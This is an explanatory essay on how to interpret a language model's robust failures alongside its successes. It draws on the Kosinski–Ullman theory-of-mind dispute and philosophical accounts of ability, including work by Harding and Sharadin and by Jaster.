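# What one robust failure shows about a model's ability when it has many successes

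## How did the dispute over one failure and many successes begin?

Large language models learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word of a passage. Researchers find out what a model can do mostly by asking it questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right. The results are hard to interpret when a model answers many questions correctly but repeatedly fails one that differs from the rest only in a small detail. The failure may be an isolated mistake, or it may mean that the correct answers were weaker evidence of the model's ability than they seemed. In their survey of the field, *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) remark that what good scores reveal about how a model works remains highly disputed.

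The dispute took much of its present shape in 2023, in an exchange between Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, and Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard. They discussed theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or know.

### The false-belief tasks

Psychologists test children for theory of mind with stories in which somebody is mistaken. The mistake is necessary because if everyone in the story knew the truth, a child could answer any question about their beliefs by reporting the facts, without thinking about anyone's mind.

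One such test is the unexpected contents task, which Perner, Leekam and Wimmer introduced in 1987. The experimenter shows a child a crayon box that turns out to hold sweets, and asks what another person who has not looked inside will think is in it. The right answer is crayons. In Wimmer and Perner's unexpected transfer task (1983), a character puts an object in one place and leaves, and somebody else moves it. In the familiar version, Sally hides a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the child says where Sally will look. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026), summarizing the developmental studies, reports that children under about four tend to answer with the real location, while older preschoolers succeed.

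### Kosinski's claim

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave written versions of both tasks to a series of language models. The best was GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. Because the classic stories might have been in the model's training text, research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote twenty new stories of each type. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, cannot see into it, and reads the label. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away, and then John comes home.

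Kosinski gave the model the story followed by the beginning of a sentence and looked at the next word. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so an experimenter can see which word the model favours and by how much. After "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% and "popcorn" 0%. When the sentence had Sam open the bag and look inside, it gave "popcorn" 100%, so it had tracked the real contents. A less direct sentence, in which Sam is delighted with her find because she loves eating a certain food, gave "chocolate" 82% and "popcorn" 14%. In the cat story, the model gave the basket 98%, both for where John thinks the cat is and for where he will look.

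Kosinski counted a task as solved only if the model gave the right word in three such completions and in three more for a mirror-image story with the two key words swapped. GPT-3.5 solved 17 of the 20 contents tasks and all 20 transfer tasks, about 92% overall, which he compared with the performance of nine-year-old children. The smaller and older models solved almost none. He also shuffled the words of each of the two sample stories into 10,000 random orders to test whether the presence of certain words alone produced the answers. On the shuffled text, GPT-3.5 gave the right pattern 3% of the time for the popcorn story and 11% for the cat story, both below the 12.5% expected from choosing between two words at random.

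Kosinski suggested that something like theory of mind may have emerged in these models as a by-product of their improving language skills. He allowed that they might instead be relying on some unknown pattern in text, but said psychologists would then have to ask what their tests had been measuring in children.

The version he published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), has a harder test and a more guarded title. Each task has eight scenarios: a false-belief story, three controls, and mirror images of those four. The controls change the story slightly so that the character should believe the truth. For example, Sam looks into the bag, or a cousin tells her what it holds. On this test, GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4, a newer model, solved 75%, about the level of six-year-olds. According to the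 abstract, a "ToM-like ability" may have emerged.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, a preprint of the revised study, Kosinski (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 scored 90% on the original items, 60% after he revised them at the reviewers' request, and 20% once he added the controls. GPT-3.5 had produced the first paper's headline result, but its score was now below that of the average three-year-old.

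GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks in the revised study, but each task involved 16 completions, and a single wrong one failed the whole task. A model that got each completion right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would solve only about 19% of the tasks (0.9^16). GPT-3.5's errors were probably not independent, but the 20% figure still doesn't show that it got four in five completions wrong.

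### Ullman's eight altered stories

In Discover Magazine's *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?*, Ullman said of Kosinski's claim, "If it were true, it would be a watershed moment." His reply, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023), came out soon after the first preprint. He kept Kosinski's set-up and best model, GPT-3.5, but altered the popcorn story and the cat story in four ways each.

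An altered story like this is a task variant, which is a test item whose wording or details are changed so that the right answer changes, or stays the same, for a reason the tester can state. In the simplest variant, Ullman made the bag transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn inside, whatever is on the label. The right completion changes from "chocolate" to "popcorn", but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability.

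In another variant, the bag is opaque again, but Sam cannot read, so the label gives her no reason to expect chocolate. The model still assigned a 98% probability to "chocolate". Ullman changed little more than a preposition in the cat story. John leaves the cat *on* the basket, Mark moves it *onto* the box, and John comes back from school and looks around the room, where the cat is in plain view. The model assigned a 97% probability to John thinking that the cat was on the basket.

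The last variant leaves the objects and their arrangement unchanged. John and Mark both return, and the question is about Mark, who moved the cat himself. Ullman thought a model that reasons about minds should find the question about Mark no harder than the one about John, but a model that has picked up the pattern "people in these stories look in the wrong place" would give the same answer for both. GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to Mark thinking the cat was in the basket he had taken it out of.

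The table lists all eight. The second question is what Sam loves eating in the popcorn stories, and where the character will look in the cat stories.

| What Ullman changed | What the character believes | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate 95%, popcorn 0% | chocolate 36%, popcorn 58% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate 98%, popcorn 0% | chocolate 78%, popcorn 15% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | chocolate 97%, popcorn 2% | chocolate 81%, popcorn 13% |
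| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate 87%, popcorn 10% | chocolate 63%, popcorn 35% |
| The cat's containers are transparent (a chest and a box) | chest 94%, box 0% | chest 90%, box 2% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | basket 97%, box 0% | basket 74%, box 25% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | basket 97%, box 0% | basket 94%, box 3% |
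| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | basket 99%, box 1% | basket 54%, box 43% |

The model favoured the wrong word in fifteen of the sixteen cells, all except the second question about the transparent bag. The margins vary widely, and the model was close to 50/50 on where Mark will look.

Some of the stories are also clearer than others. The cat variants keep a sentence from Kosinski's original saying that John does not know what happened while he was out, even though Mark told him in a phone call. In the last variant, the sentence also applies to Mark, who does know. These inconsistencies could confuse a reader, but the story about the woman who cannot read has none like them.

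### A failure that depended on a space

Ullman's paper corrects an earlier version, which reported that GPT-3.5 gave the wrong word on both questions about the transparent bag when it had done so only on the first. As far as Ullman could tell, the discrepancy came from an extra space he had accidentally typed before the sentence in which Sam finds the bag. With the extra space, GPT-3.5's top answer for the food Sam loves eating was "chocolate", at 53%, and without it the top answer was "popcorn", at 58%.

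An extra space doesn't affect what anyone believes. A wrong answer that appears or disappears with that space is fragile, and it would be rash to conclude much from it about theory of mind in either direction. The right answer on the single-spaced text is just as fragile. The reported answer about what Sam believes is different because the model gave 95% probability to the wrong word and none to the right one.

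A robust failure is a wrong answer that persists when the tester samples the same item again and rewords it. Resampling is necessary because language models normally choose their words partly at random, and rewording is necessary because a result may depend on the exact phrasing. A slip is an occasional wrong answer on an item that the model usually gets right. People also make slips in mental arithmetic, and nobody takes one slip as proof that a person cannot add.

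A high probability on the wrong word comes from one wording of one story, so showing that a failure is robust requires testing other versions. Ullman tested some of these. The model still made the error with the transparent containers when he added that John looks carefully around the room, and it also got a version wrong in which the containers were opaque and the cat's tail stuck out of the box.

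Pi, Vadaparty, Bergen and colleagues (2024) later tested this more systematically in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. They used fourteen stories with transparent containers and sampled each model twenty times per story, at a setting that lets its answers vary. A later release of GPT-3.5 was right 22% of the time and GPT-4 20%, while guessing between the two words offered would have given 50%. Replacing "transparent" with "see-through" made no significant difference, nor did adding that anyone can see inside.

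The test across fourteen stories used the indirect question about what the character loves eating, the same question on which Ullman had to withdraw his result. His single case was fragile, but the failure across the fourteen stories was robust.

### From the failures to a conclusion about ability

Ullman expected an objection. His variants might be outliers, and if one side of the scales holds 20 successes and the other a single failure, surely the model should pass. (The numbers are his illustration. His own evidence was eight variants of two stories, on one model.)

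Ullman answered with an example from arithmetic. Somebody claims that a machine has learned to multiply, but others suspect that it has only memorized pairs of questions and answers. The machine gets 100 simple questions right, such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is just over 99%, but Ullman thinks it would be a mistake to pass the machine on that basis. A general procedure for multiplying works on large numbers as well as small ones, so the failure suggests that the machine never had one.

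The example depends heavily on two details. First, we already suspect memorization before the machine fails, and a machine with a memorized table would also get the easy questions right. Second, the machine fails completely. If it had answered 55,583 instead of 55,593, we might well suspect a dropped digit somewhere in a sound calculation.

The dispute rests on an old distinction between competence, what a system can do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. Performance can be a poor guide to competence. A tired bookkeeper who drops a digit still knows how to add, while a child who has memorized the times table can answer 5 × 5 but may have no idea how to multiply numbers outside the table. Test scores measure performance. Kosinski inferred competence from good performance on forty tasks, and Ullman inferred a lack of competence from bad performance on a few variants. The argument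 since then has been about whether either inference is valid.

Others shared Ullman's suspicion of memorization. A critique in Communications of the ACM, whose writers came across his paper on the day they were about to post, similarly argued that training text is so full of the classic false-belief experiments that success on them shows little. A clean check would be to retrain the model on text with every mention of those experiments removed, but the critique's writers did not expect anyone to do that. Kosinski's newly written stories only partly meet the worry, because they put the textbook plot in new words.

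Ullman also advised starting with a strong presumption that a model does not have theory of mind, rather than treating both possibilities as equally likely, and letting outlying failures outweigh the average rate of success. Many scientists are sceptical by default, but he saw a special danger here because people readily see minds where there are none. They see faces in clouds and ascribe mental states to the wind and to germs.

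A reader may accept this presumption without accepting the multiplication example, or the reverse. The special justification for the presumption is that observers are biased toward seeing minds in things. This bias matters a great deal when the claim is about understanding other people, but hardly at all when it is about arithmetic, since few people are tempted to see a mind in a pocket calculator.

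Ullman ended his case by declining to supply a benchmark or a generator, a procedure that produces any number of variants. A defender of the models could fairly object that eight handmade stories are not a systematic test, and ask for a generator. Ullman replied that he could suggest principled ways to make variants, such as changing what a character can see, adding testimony from a trusted person, or asking about everyone in the story. But he argued that once a generator exists, a model can train on masses of its output and pass, and passing would not show whether it had learned to reason about beliefs or had only covered the space of possible examples more densely. In a footnote, he apologized that his own paper would likely contribute to this problem.

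The worry is reasonable, and *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) repeats it under the name "training away". Because of it, however, Ullman did not list every case he tried, so his eight stories show that GPT-3.5 failed in certain ways but give no estimate of how often it would fail on stories of that kind.

Later models do much better on such items. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote a new task based on each of Ullman's principles, in case newer models had trained on the originals. They found that models that reason at length before answering are consistently more robust to alterations.

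## What is claimed when a model is said to have an ability?

Kosinski and Ullman disagree partly about what it means for a model to "have" theory of mind. Kosinski relied on a success rate, while Ullman's multiplication example was about the procedure behind a machine's answers. A model can have a high success rate without a sound procedure, or have a sound procedure but often carry it out badly. The ambiguity is easier to see with addition, where nobody disputes the right answers.

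### Five claims about adding whole numbers

Suppose somebody says that a model can add pairs of whole numbers with up to twenty digits each when asked in ordinary English. Even a claim this specific could mean at least five things.

| Claim | What it means for addition |
|---|---|
| Exceptionless claim | The model gives the right sum for every one of these pairs, every time. |
| General-method claim | The model's answers come from a procedure that is correct for every pair, although the model may sometimes make an error in carrying it out. |
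| Reliability claim | The model gives the right sum at least, say, 95% of the time, for a stated way of choosing the pairs and a stated range of wordings and settings. |
| Partial-ability claim | The model can add to some degree or in some parts of the domain, for example up to six digits, or whenever no column needs a carry. |
| Existence claim | There are some conditions in which the model gives the right sum, for example when the prompt tells it to write out every column. |

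If the exceptionless claim is true, so are the reliability, partial-ability and existence claims. The general-method claim is different because it is about how the model produces its answers. A model might add column by column, a method that is correct for every pair of numbers, but get each column wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, it will get all twenty columns right when adding two twenty-digit numbers only about 82% of the time (0.99^20). The general-method claim is true of this model, even though a claim that it is 95% reliable on numbers of that length is false.

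A model could also be right every time because it has stored the answers. There are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers (90 × 90), so a table of their sums would be small. Looking up sums in a complete and correct table is also a procedure that is correct for every pair, so the general-method claim means little for two-digit addition. It means much more for numbers of up to twenty digits, because there are 10^40 pairs of those and no machine could hold the table.

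Reliability claims depend heavily on how the tester chooses the items. For example, a model might add perfectly up to nineteen digits but always fail if either number has twenty. If the tester picks each number at random from all whole numbers below 10^20, nine in ten will have twenty digits, and the model will get about 1% of the sums right. If the tester instead picks a random length from one to twenty for each number, and then a random number of that length, the same model will get about 90% right. Both figures are correct, but neither means much unless the reader knows how the tester chose the numbers.

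The existence claim is the weakest of the five, and it may not be enough to justify the word "can". Boylan observes in *Abilities and Success* that once somebody has sunk a putt or surfed a wave, we have to concede that they were able to do it. But if I say beforehand that I can surf that wave, I seem to be claiming that it is within my control. One success would not show that, because it could be a fluke.

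### Luck, poor conditions and coincidence

Researchers who test models seldom say which of these claims they are making. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, suggest that most of them in practice combine an existence claim with a reliability claim. On this view, a model can do a task if there are some background conditions in which it does the task reliably across the relevant test items. Harding and Sharadin call this the orthodox analysis, after a similar account of what "can" means when applied to people.

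Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the mathematical function at its core, which turns a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) into a score for each possible next token. They count everything around that function as background conditions, including the prompt and how a program splits text into tokens and picks the next token from the scores. They also separate a test item from the text that presents it. For example, the pair (23, 34) is an item, and "What is 23 + 34?" is one of many ways to present it to a model. In these terms, Ullman's accidental extra space changed the background conditions but not the item.

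Harding and Sharadin develop the orthodox analysis from a cruder view. A naive tester gives the model one item under one set of conditions, and concludes that it has the ability if it succeeds and lacks it if it fails.

A model can succeed once by luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a system called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token uniformly at random from its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and "57" is one of them, UNIFORM has a 1 in 50,000 chance of starting its reply to "What is 23 + 34?" with the right number. It could also produce any other text, so if one possible success were enough, UNIFORM would be able to add and to write sonnets. Harding and Sharadin think very few ability claims are true of UNIFORM, so they require a model to succeed reliably. How reliably depends on the ability. With hate speech, for example, people may worry if a model would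 produce it in any situation at all.

A single failure may reflect bad conditions rather than a lack of ability. In one example, Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He performs worse if he is distracted or the room is badly lit, but his competence stays the same. Language models are also very sensitive to their conditions. Researchers have raised models' scores without changing the models themselves, by putting worked examples in the prompt, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and in one case changing how the text splits into tokens. The orthodox analysis allows for this sensitivity because it requires only that the model do well under some conditions.

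Harding and Sharadin also require an analysis of ability to rule out success by coincidence, which the orthodox analysis does not do. Suppose that Kevin sorts a large set of vases almost perfectly, but only because he has seen them all before and memorized which were forgeries. Or suppose he is really separating the vases in good condition from those in bad condition, and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. He is reliable in both cases, but he is doing something other than detecting forgeries that happens to give the right results.

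A model can also be right by coincidence. If a user tells it to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34, its reply of 57 will be correct, but nobody would take this as evidence that it can add. The same goes if the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60 and the model happens to produce 57. In principle, a tester could write the right sum into every prompt and tell the model to repeat it. The model would then succeed on every pair of numbers, and according to the orthodox analysis it would be able to add.

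Harding and Sharadin also give real cases. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that simple rules, such as answering yes when the two sentences shared enough words, could explain much of its success. When they wrote items on which these rules gave the wrong answer, BERT did worse. In another case, Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorized a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs used to test causal reasoning.

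Memorization does not always count against an ability, though. Harding and Sharadin say that if Kevin had memorized every Ming vase there is, it would be fair to say he can detect forgeries. His success is a coincidence only if there could be a vase for which his memory would give the wrong answer. The same holds for memorizing a complete table of two-digit sums.

### What it means for a model to "try"

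To exclude coincidences, Harding and Sharadin add the condition that the model is trying to do the task. Roughly, a model has an ability if it would reliably succeed if it tried. They use "trying" for convenience to mean that the best explanation of the model's output is that it was directed at the task, which doesn't require the model to have a will or be an agent. More precisely, a model is able to do a task if there are some background conditions in which its output is reliably correct across the test items when it tries.

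This definition needs some way to tell when a model is trying. Harding and Sharadin propose a test with two parts. The output should change when the tester changes something relevant to the task and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. If a model replies 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", the tester can replace 23 with 24 and see whether the reply changes, then ask for "the sum of 23 and 34" and see whether it stays at 57. A model following an instruction to output 57 will fail the first part, and a model producing random numbers between 50 and 60 will probably fail the second.

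A model can count as trying even when its output is wrong, since otherwise no model could try and fail. But this makes the two-part test quite weak by itself. A model that multiplied whenever it saw a plus sign would reply 782 to 23 + 34 and 816 to 24 + 34, and it would still reply 782 after the rewording of 23 + 34, so it would pass as trying to add. The fuller definition excludes it, because multiplying explains these replies better than adding does. Harding and Sharadin therefore tell testers to look for changes to the input for which the rival explanations predict different outputs. One such change is from 23 + 34 to 22 + 35, which leaves the sum at 57 but lowers the product from 782 to 770.

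GPT-3.5 responded to some relevant changes in the popcorn story, such as Sam looking into the bag, but not to others, such as the bag being transparent. Harding and Sharadin do not say how many relevant changes a model must respond to, so it is hard to say whether GPT-3.5 was "trying" to work out Sam's beliefs. They do admit that for a task like translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, which leaves nothing for the second part of the test. They also admit that if two abilities would produce the same outputs in all conditions, no test of behaviour can tell them apart, so a researcher may have to look inside the model.

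In an evaluation, Harding and Sharadin would have the tester decide in advance how to check whether the model is trying, discard every output that fails that check, right or wrong, and calculate the success rate on the rest. This would exclude correct answers recalled from memory as well as refusals to answer, and few outputs might remain. A model that tried on only ten items out of a thousand and got all ten right would have a perfect score, but they warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries only on a narrow range of items.

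The distinction between not trying and not being able helps explain why a safety-trained model seldom produces hate speech, yet the right prompt can often still get it to. Developers often do this training with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between a model's outputs and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Harding and Sharadin argue that this makes the model try to produce hate speech less often, but has little effect on whether it succeeds when it tries.

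But suppose the tuning worked so well that no prompt could ever get the model to try. It may still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, and Harding and Sharadin's account would then imply that it still has the ability, even though the tuning seems to have removed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a human version of the problem, which Keith Lehrer devised in 1968. Someone has such a strong aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood, that he cannot choose to take one. He would take one if he chose to, but it seems wrong to say that he is able to.

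Trying to do something can also prevent a person from doing it. Harding and Sharadin mention a person who can dance but gets so nervous when she tries that she only flails about. To cover both kinds of case, they suggest a definition from Mandelkern and colleagues, who say that a person is able to do something if some action is available to her such that, if she tried *that* action, she would do the thing. The dancer might dance if she tried to listen to the music, but no such action is available to the man with the sweets.

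The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this does not explain what makes an action available, which was the hard part of Lehrer's case. For language models, Harding and Sharadin answer that an action is available to the extent that the model gives a high probability to text that would count as doing it. The perfectly tuned model would give almost no probability to anything that leads to hate speech, so the repaired account would also imply that the ability is gone.

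### Why an ability can survive failures

When a good golfer misses an easy putt, we don't conclude that she can't putt. But the miss is a problem for the simplest "would if she tried" account of ability, because she tried and missed. One solution is to distinguish between general and specific abilities. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racket and a ball has the specific ability to serve, because nothing prevents her from serving. If she is miles from the nearest court and has no racket, she lacks the specific ability but still has the general ability from her training. Similarly, the golfer may have lacked the specific ability to sink that putt at that moment and still have the general ability to sink putts like it.

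People who ask whether a model has theory of mind, or whether it can add, are usually asking about a general ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Simon Kittle's distinction between global and local abilities, which is a matter of degree. A player who can serve only when there is no wind and the court is in perfect condition has a very local ability. It is still a general ability, because she has it even when she is nowhere near such a court. Many claims that a model has a partial ability are claims about local abilities.

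The golfer's case suggests that we should ask how often somebody would succeed, instead of whether she would. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, builds an account on this idea, which she calls the success view. Somebody has an ability if she succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. The number that matters is what Jaster calls the modal success rate:

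modal success rate = (relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it and does it) / (relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it)

"Modal" means that the count includes situations that never happen. Jaster contrasts the modal success rate with a track record, which is the proportion of successes among actual attempts. A track record is only evidence of the modal success rate. A darts player who has thrown three times in her life and hit the bull's eye each time has a perfect track record, but her modal success rate may be very low. Kosinski's 92% is part of GPT-3.5's track record, and Jaster would ask what we can infer from it about the model's success on stories Kosinski did not write.

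Jaster also covers abilities that involve no intention, such as smelling or digesting, which matters here because a language model may not intend anything. For such abilities she counts situations with a suitable trigger, meaning one to which the behaviour would be a successful response. A question in a prompt could presumably be the trigger for a model.

On the success view, someone can have a general ability and still fail sometimes, because the ability requires success in a sufficiently high proportion of situations, which need not be all of them. A swimmer who gets a cramp doesn't lose her general ability to swim, and for the same reason one lucky success doesn't give anyone a general ability. For the most specific abilities, we hold every detail of the situation fixed, including what the person intends. That leaves only one situation to count, so a single failure shows that the person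 was unable to do it right then.

Jaster lets the context determine how high a proportion is high enough. She also considers how well people do things, not just how often. A pianist who always gets through a piece but plays it badly is reliable but achieves little. Jaster combines the two in a toy formula for the overall rate, (m × R) + (n × A), where R is reliability, A is the quality of the performances, and m and n reflect how much each matters in the context. For a bank that uses a model to add up accounts, n might be zero, because a sum that is nearly right is of no use. A teacher who gives marks for showing the working might set n higher.

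A usually stands for the average quality, but Jaster thinks the worst performance may matter instead in some contexts. Her example is an emergency doctor, whom we might judge by how few people die in her care rather than by how many recover completely. So even on an account that uses proportions, a rare failure can weigh heavily if it is bad enough.

Much of the dispute about GPT-3.5 is then about which situations are relevant. If they are stories like Kosinski's, with closed containers and people who have no other source of information, the model's rate is probably high. Ullman assumed that stories with see-through bags and honest friends are also relevant, which lowers the rate. Jaster's account cannot settle who is right, because on her view the relevant situations vary with the context in which somebody makes the claim.

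### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

A success rate describes a model's outputs, even when it covers situations that never happen, but people who ask whether a model really has an ability often want to know how it gets its answers. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two main kinds of account of understanding, which is not quite the same as ability but raises the same problem. On model-based accounts, understanding consists in what a system has inside it, such as a representation of how one quantity depends on another, while on ability-based accounts it consists in what the system does, such as how well it performs or how far it generalizes to new cases.

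Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object will fall in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of how far an object was observed to fall in one second, in two seconds, and so on. EQUATION calculates the distance from the formula d = ½gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores air friction, so its answers are sometimes wrong when the table's are right. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

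Two scientists accept all of this and still disagree. Dr Benchmark thinks that understanding consists at least partly in performing well on the test, and concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding. Dr Decode treats test performance as only indirect evidence of understanding, and thinks EQUATION understands more because it captures something about the process that produces the data. More accurate scoring would not resolve their disagreement, because they disagree about what understanding is.

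However, Dr Benchmark's view can also favour EQUATION. Most researchers care about performance on cases beyond the test, and the two systems differ on new times. For 2.5 seconds, EQUATION answers about 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has no answer if its table covers only whole seconds. Suppose that LOOK-UP gets every new time wrong and EQUATION stays at 76%. EQUATION will then have the higher score if new times make up more than about 8% of the items. Someone who holds an ability-based account and cares about generalization can therefore agree with Dr Decode about which system is better.

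Both kinds of account have difficulties. For model-based accounts, somebody has to say which internal properties matter and how to detect them. A representation also seems insufficient if it has no effect. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person who keeps misapplying Newton's law of gravitation even though her brain encodes corresponding information. We might hesitate to say she understands the law. For ability-based accounts, it is hard to decide which ability a given performance shows. If EQUATION does well for objects in a vacuum, it might understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum.

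### Which of the two can predict a fall?

Asking about ability instead of understanding means asking whether each system can predict how far an object will fall in a given time. The exceptionless claim is false of both, since both make mistakes on the test. The reliability claim that a system gets at least 80% of this test right is true of LOOK-UP and false of EQUATION. If the threshold is 70%, the claim is true of both. Both can also predict the distance correctly under some conditions and in some parts of the domain.

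Whether the general-method claim is true of EQUATION depends on the domain. A formula that leaves out air friction is wrong for some objects that fall through air, so EQUATION's mistakes there come from the procedure itself, not from slips in carrying it out. The claim is true for objects in a vacuum. It could even be true of LOOK-UP, if the domain is only the times in its table and all the entries are right.

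LOOK-UP at first passes Harding and Sharadin's test for trying. Its answer changes when the tester asks about three seconds instead of two, and a version that accepts ordinary English would give the same answer for "2 seconds" and "two seconds". But testing it on a time outside the table shows that retrieving entries explains its outputs better than predicting falls does. Harding and Sharadin would therefore probably deny that LOOK-UP has the general ability. They also say, however, that a system can have an ability in the setting where people use it, as Kevin might do good work for an auctioneer who shows him only vases he has seen before. If nobody asks about a time outside the table, LOOK-UP has the ability in that setting. EQUATION passes the test for trying, and the remaining question is whether 76% is reliable enough.

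On Jaster's account, the answer depends on which falls are relevant. If every time between zero and ten seconds is relevant, a table with a few dozen entries covers almost none of them, so LOOK-UP's modal success rate is close to zero. EQUATION's rate should be high for steel balls over short drops and very low for feathers.

When new times are considered, EQUATION has the deeper understanding on most of these accounts, though for different reasons. Dr Decode would have preferred EQUATION before anybody tried a new time, because of the formula inside it. On an ability-based account, EQUATION is better because it gets the new times right. If only the times in LOOK-UP's table matter, Dr Decode will still say that EQUATION has the deeper understanding, but Dr Benchmark will have no reason to agree.

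## When can a single failure refute an ability claim?

One failure refutes any claim that implies there will be no failures. For example, the claim that a model correctly adds every pair of whole numbers of up to twenty digits implies that it will answer 57 to 23 + 34. If the model answers 58, the claim is false, however many other sums it gets right. Logicians call this modus tollens: if A is true then B is true, B is false, so A is false.

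A right answer doesn't prove the claim in the same way. The argument "If the model can add, it will answer 57; it answered 57, so it can add" is an example of the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A model that answers 57 to every question would also have answered 57 here.

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that brain researchers often commit this fallacy when writing about artificial neural networks, which include language models. The researchers see that a network's behaviour or internal activity correlates with data from people, and conclude that the network does what people do. Guest and Martin would start instead from the premise that if a network does what people do, its results will correlate with the data from people. A lack of correlation then counts against the claim that the network does what people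 do, but a correlation alone doesn't prove it. For example, two mantelpiece clocks can have identical faces though one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip, and nobody could learn how the first works by opening up the second.

They also complain that researchers draw strong conclusions from a network's successes but not from its failures. For example, an image-recognition network may label a photo of a panda as a gibbon after a change to the pixels that people can't see. Researchers tend to say that the network needs different training or some extra mechanism, and seldom conclude that it was unlike human vision all along. The network may well need these, but anyone who explains failures this way should look just as hard for other explanations of the successes.

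In a footnote, Guest and Martin say they do not recommend applying deductive rules to inductive problems. Right answers can be good evidence of an ability without proving it, and we rarely have better evidence of people's abilities.

The strength of the evidence depends on what we already know about whoever gives the answers. Ullman argues that a theory-of-mind test can be valid for children even if a model passes it without having theory of mind. Children have seen far less text than a language model, and we have reason to think their minds work differently. He compares this to hearing "have a nice day". It would be rude to ignore a person who says it, but we can ignore a recording set off by a detector at the door.

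### Duhem's problem

Most ability claims don't imply a right answer without some help. To get from "GPT-3.5 can work out what people believe" to "GPT-3.5 will say that Sam expects popcorn", we also have to assume that the model understood the story, had room to do whatever computation the question needs, and did not make a slip. These are auxiliary assumptions. With them, the argument is:

(ability and understanding and room to compute and no slip) → right answer

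The answer was wrong.

So at least one of the four is missing.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists who test a hypothesis also rely on theories about their instruments. If the prediction fails, the experiment does not show whether the hypothesis or one of those theories is wrong. Similarly, a wrong answer refutes an ability claim only if we have separate reasons to accept the auxiliary assumptions.

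Ullman runs into Duhem's problem with the story in which the cat sits on the basket instead of in it. He says GPT-3.5's error may reflect a failure of theory of mind, of understanding the scene, of reasoning about relations such as "in" and "on", or more than one of these. A model that misread "on" as "in" would give the wrong answer about John even if it reasoned perfectly about his beliefs.

The failed item also has to be one that the claimed ability covers. Harding and Sharadin use the example of Kevin, who is claimed to be able to spot forged Ming vases. If we test him on Yuan vases instead, we learn about his ability with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are similar. A failure on Yuan vases would not refute the claim that he can spot a forged Ming vase.

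### The five claims after one robust failure

The five claims from the addition example differ in how many extra assumptions they need to imply a right answer, so the same failure affects them differently. The table assumes that the item is within the claim's domain and that the tester's answer is correct.

| Claim | What one robust failure does to it |
|---|---|
| Exceptionless claim | Refutes it. The claim allows no exceptions, so the cause of the failure doesn't matter, and even a slip would be enough. |
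| General-method claim | Refutes it only together with the auxiliary assumptions. The model may have a correct procedure and be unable to carry it out on this item. |
| Reliability claim | Lowers the estimated success rate. How far depends on how common items of this kind are in the stated range. |
| Partial-ability claim | Marks a boundary. The ability does not extend to this item, at least under these conditions. |
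| Existence claim | Leaves it untouched. Failing under some conditions is compatible with succeeding under others. |

People most easily overestimate or underestimate what a single failure shows when the claim is about reliability. A single item is usually a tiny part of the range, so failing it barely changes the success rate. But if the model would fail every item of the same kind, and such items make up a tenth of the range, the model cannot be right more than 90% of the time. The tester therefore needs to test more items of that kind to find out whether the failure is typical.

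A robust failure is stronger evidence than a single wrong answer that a model lacks a general method, because a slip is unlikely to explain it. But a lack of room to compute the answer could still explain it, since that limit would usually affect every attempt.

### Multiplication in the head

Ullman's imaginary machine solved 100 easy multiplication problems and then failed on 213 × 261, so it does not multiply every pair of numbers correctly. But Ullman's conclusion is about whether the machine uses a general method, and reaching it requires additional assumptions.

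Suppose we put the same question, 213 × 261, to a woman who learned long multiplication at school, and don't let her write anything down. She has to work out 213 × 1 = 213, 213 × 60 = 12,780 and 213 × 200 = 42,600, remember all three, and add them. She answers 54,593 instead of 55,593 because she forgot to carry a one into the thousands. She might get it wrong again tomorrow, and again if we ask for 261 × 213, so her failure could be robust. But she has still learned a general method, because she gets the right answer when we give her a pencil and paper.

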